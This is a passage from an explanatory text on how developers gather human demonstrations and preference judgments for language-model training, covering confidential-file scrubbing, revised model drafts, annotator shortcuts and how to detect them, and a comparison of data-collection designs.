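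OpenAI told contractors to remove personal and confidential information, and offered them a ChatGPT-based tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to help. Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, told Wired that a lab takes a great risk when it trusts contractors to decide what is confidential. Legal experts also warned that scrubbing can miss information embedded in code or clear only from context.

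Suppose a file contains 40 confidential details and the contractor catches each with a probability of 98 percent. The chance that at least one remains is 55 percent (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). Removing these details carefully is tedious, and the former employer suffers most of the harm if the contractor rushes. Contractors who are spared the writing can therefore still have a reason to cut corners when they remove confidential details.

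### Revising a model's draft

If many writers use chatbots anyway, a developer can supply one openly. The developer generates a draft with a model it has chosen, saves the draft and records every change the person makes. This shows which words came from the model, which text detectors can't reliably determine when human and model writing are mixed. The developer can also choose a model whose terms permit training on its output, which would have solved Databricks' legal problem.

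Few researchers seem to explicitly allow AI use. Of the 44 in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* who had noticed chatbot-written answers, only one reported having done so.

WANLI, a 2022 dataset for natural language inference, is an early example. Liu and colleagues had GPT-3 write new sentence pairs modelled on MultiNLI examples that were difficult for a trained model, and filtered the results automatically. Crowdworkers then labelled each pair and could revise or discard it. A model trained on WANLI did better on eight outside tests than one trained on MultiNLI, which is about four times as large.

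The workers had revised fewer than 4 percent of the pairs in the final dataset. This could mean that the filtered drafts were good, or that workers accepted faulty ones. The rate of revision alone cannot settle the matter. If people change drafts only to fix faults, the share they change is

$$r = \varepsilon k$$

where ε is the share of drafts that are faulty and *k* the share of faults they catch. A rate of 4 percent fits careful people with 4 percent faulty drafts just as well as careless people with 40 percent.

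A developer can estimate *k* by planting mistakes in some drafts. If people catch half of the planted mistakes and change 4 percent of the ordinary drafts, about 8 percent of the ordinary drafts were faulty and about 4 percent still are. The planted mistakes have to be as hard to notice as the model's own, or the estimate of *k* will be too high.

Newer experiments suggest that people keep most of what a chatbot gives them. Most of the text in the camera pitches in Jo and Raghavan's experiment matched the chatbot's output, and Tabach's participants copied nearly everything. These results are a reason to expect people to revise drafts lightly, but they don't show that people overlook errors, because neither experiment asked people to find mistakes in a draft and it is sensible to keep good text.

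A draft can also limit what a person thinks to add. Someone who knows from experience that candle dye leaves a second stain might mention it when writing from scratch, but not notice that a fluent draft omits it. If the person writes first and the model polishes the text afterwards, the model can change its meaning and voice. The survey of researchers cites work in which even light editing by a model did this.

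### Choosing between answers

In preference comparisons, annotators choose between answers instead of writing them. People can also recognise answers that are better than any they could write, which was one of Meta's reasons for moving its Llama 2 annotators to this work.

Crowdworkers still have an incentive to save effort when they compare answers instead of writing them. Suppose reading two answers properly takes three minutes and clicking at random takes five seconds. For the crowdworker whose time is worth $0.25 a minute, clicking at random saves $0.73 worth of time, almost as much as using a chatbot saves on the four-minute writing task.

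The contractor who told Cox about choosing at random sometimes picked the worst answer to sabotage the models, but doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating. That is reasonable if several people judge each pair and the developer takes the majority verdict, but if each pair has only one judge, the developer trains on the bad choice.

Deliberately reversed judgments do more damage than random ones. Suppose careful judges prefer a full answer to a one-line answer 90 percent of the time. If a fifth of the judgments are random, the full answer wins 82 percent of the time (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50). If a fifth are the reverse of what a careful judge would choose, it wins 74 percent of the time (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10).

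The reward model learns a smaller lead in both cases. In the earlier example, 30 percent of demonstrations were one-liners, and later training reduced that share by an amount that depended on the lead. With the penalty strength β set to 1, the share would fall to 4.5 percent with careful judging, 8.6 percent with the random judgments, and 13.1 percent with the reversed ones.

Developers can catch people who choose at random by having several people judge the same pairs of responses. For LIMA, Zhou and colleagues gave two judges one point when they agreed, half a point when only one of them called a tie, and nothing otherwise. Over 50 pairs, crowdworkers scored 82 percent with each other and 81 percent with the researchers, who scored 78 percent among themselves. Someone who picks a side at random and never calls a tie would average 50 percent and almost never reach 80.

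The same check would probably miss a judge who uses a chatbot to choose. GPT-4's agreement score was 78 percent with the crowdworkers and 79 percent with the researchers. Over 50 pairs, a score near 80 percent varies by about 5 points by chance, so GPT-4 would look like a careful person. Asking judges to explain their choices doesn't solve this, because a chatbot can write the explanation too.

Careless judging also makes two models look more equal in research results than they are, because some of the choices are random. This could account for some of LIMA's 43 percent against GPT-4, but the effect was probably small, since the overall pattern was similar when GPT-4 judged the same answers.

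Judging real conversations can also intrude on users' privacy. Cox found from internal documents and users' messages that the ChatGPT conversations contractors read for Project Lily can include sensitive personal information.

### Comparing the designs

The table sets out what each design costs, what it preserves from people, and how someone could still save effort.

| Design | Main cost | Human information it keeps | Shortcut that remains |
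|---|---|---|---|
| Small selected set (LIMA) | Researchers' time | Forum users' knowledge and the researchers' chosen style | Selecting by votes and length without checking facts |
| Employees (Dolly) | Time away from their usual work | General knowledge and varied wording | Short or copied answers |
| Professional annotators (No Robots) | Wages and supervision | Wording and judgment, if they worked alone | Undisclosed chatbot use |
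| Specialists (Project Stagecraft) | At least $50 an hour, plus three reviews | Realistic requests and professional standards | Plausible tasks invented by a chatbot |
| Files from past jobs | Scrubbing and legal risk | Work done for a real purpose | Careless scrubbing or invented files |
| Revised drafts (WANLI) | Recording changes and planting mistakes | Corrections and additions | Accepting the draft unread |
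| Comparisons | Reading time, often from several judges | Preferences, but little wording or new knowledge | Choosing at random or asking a chatbot |

The right design depends on what the developer's model lacks. Comparisons are a poor way to teach a model how an accountant solves an unusual problem if neither answer contains the solution. Revised drafts may be enough for general household advice, since the model can already produce most of it and a person mainly has to catch mistakes.

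A developer can also combine the designs, for example by paying a few specialists to write 200 demonstrations under supervision, without chatbots, and buying the rest more cheaply. The supervised answers would be useful both for training and for checking the others, since a detector needs examples that people certainly wrote. If the detector flagged none of the 200, its false positive rate on similar writing would probably be below 1.5 percent. That limit would not apply to writers with a very different style, so the developer would need to choose specialists from the same range of people as the other writers.
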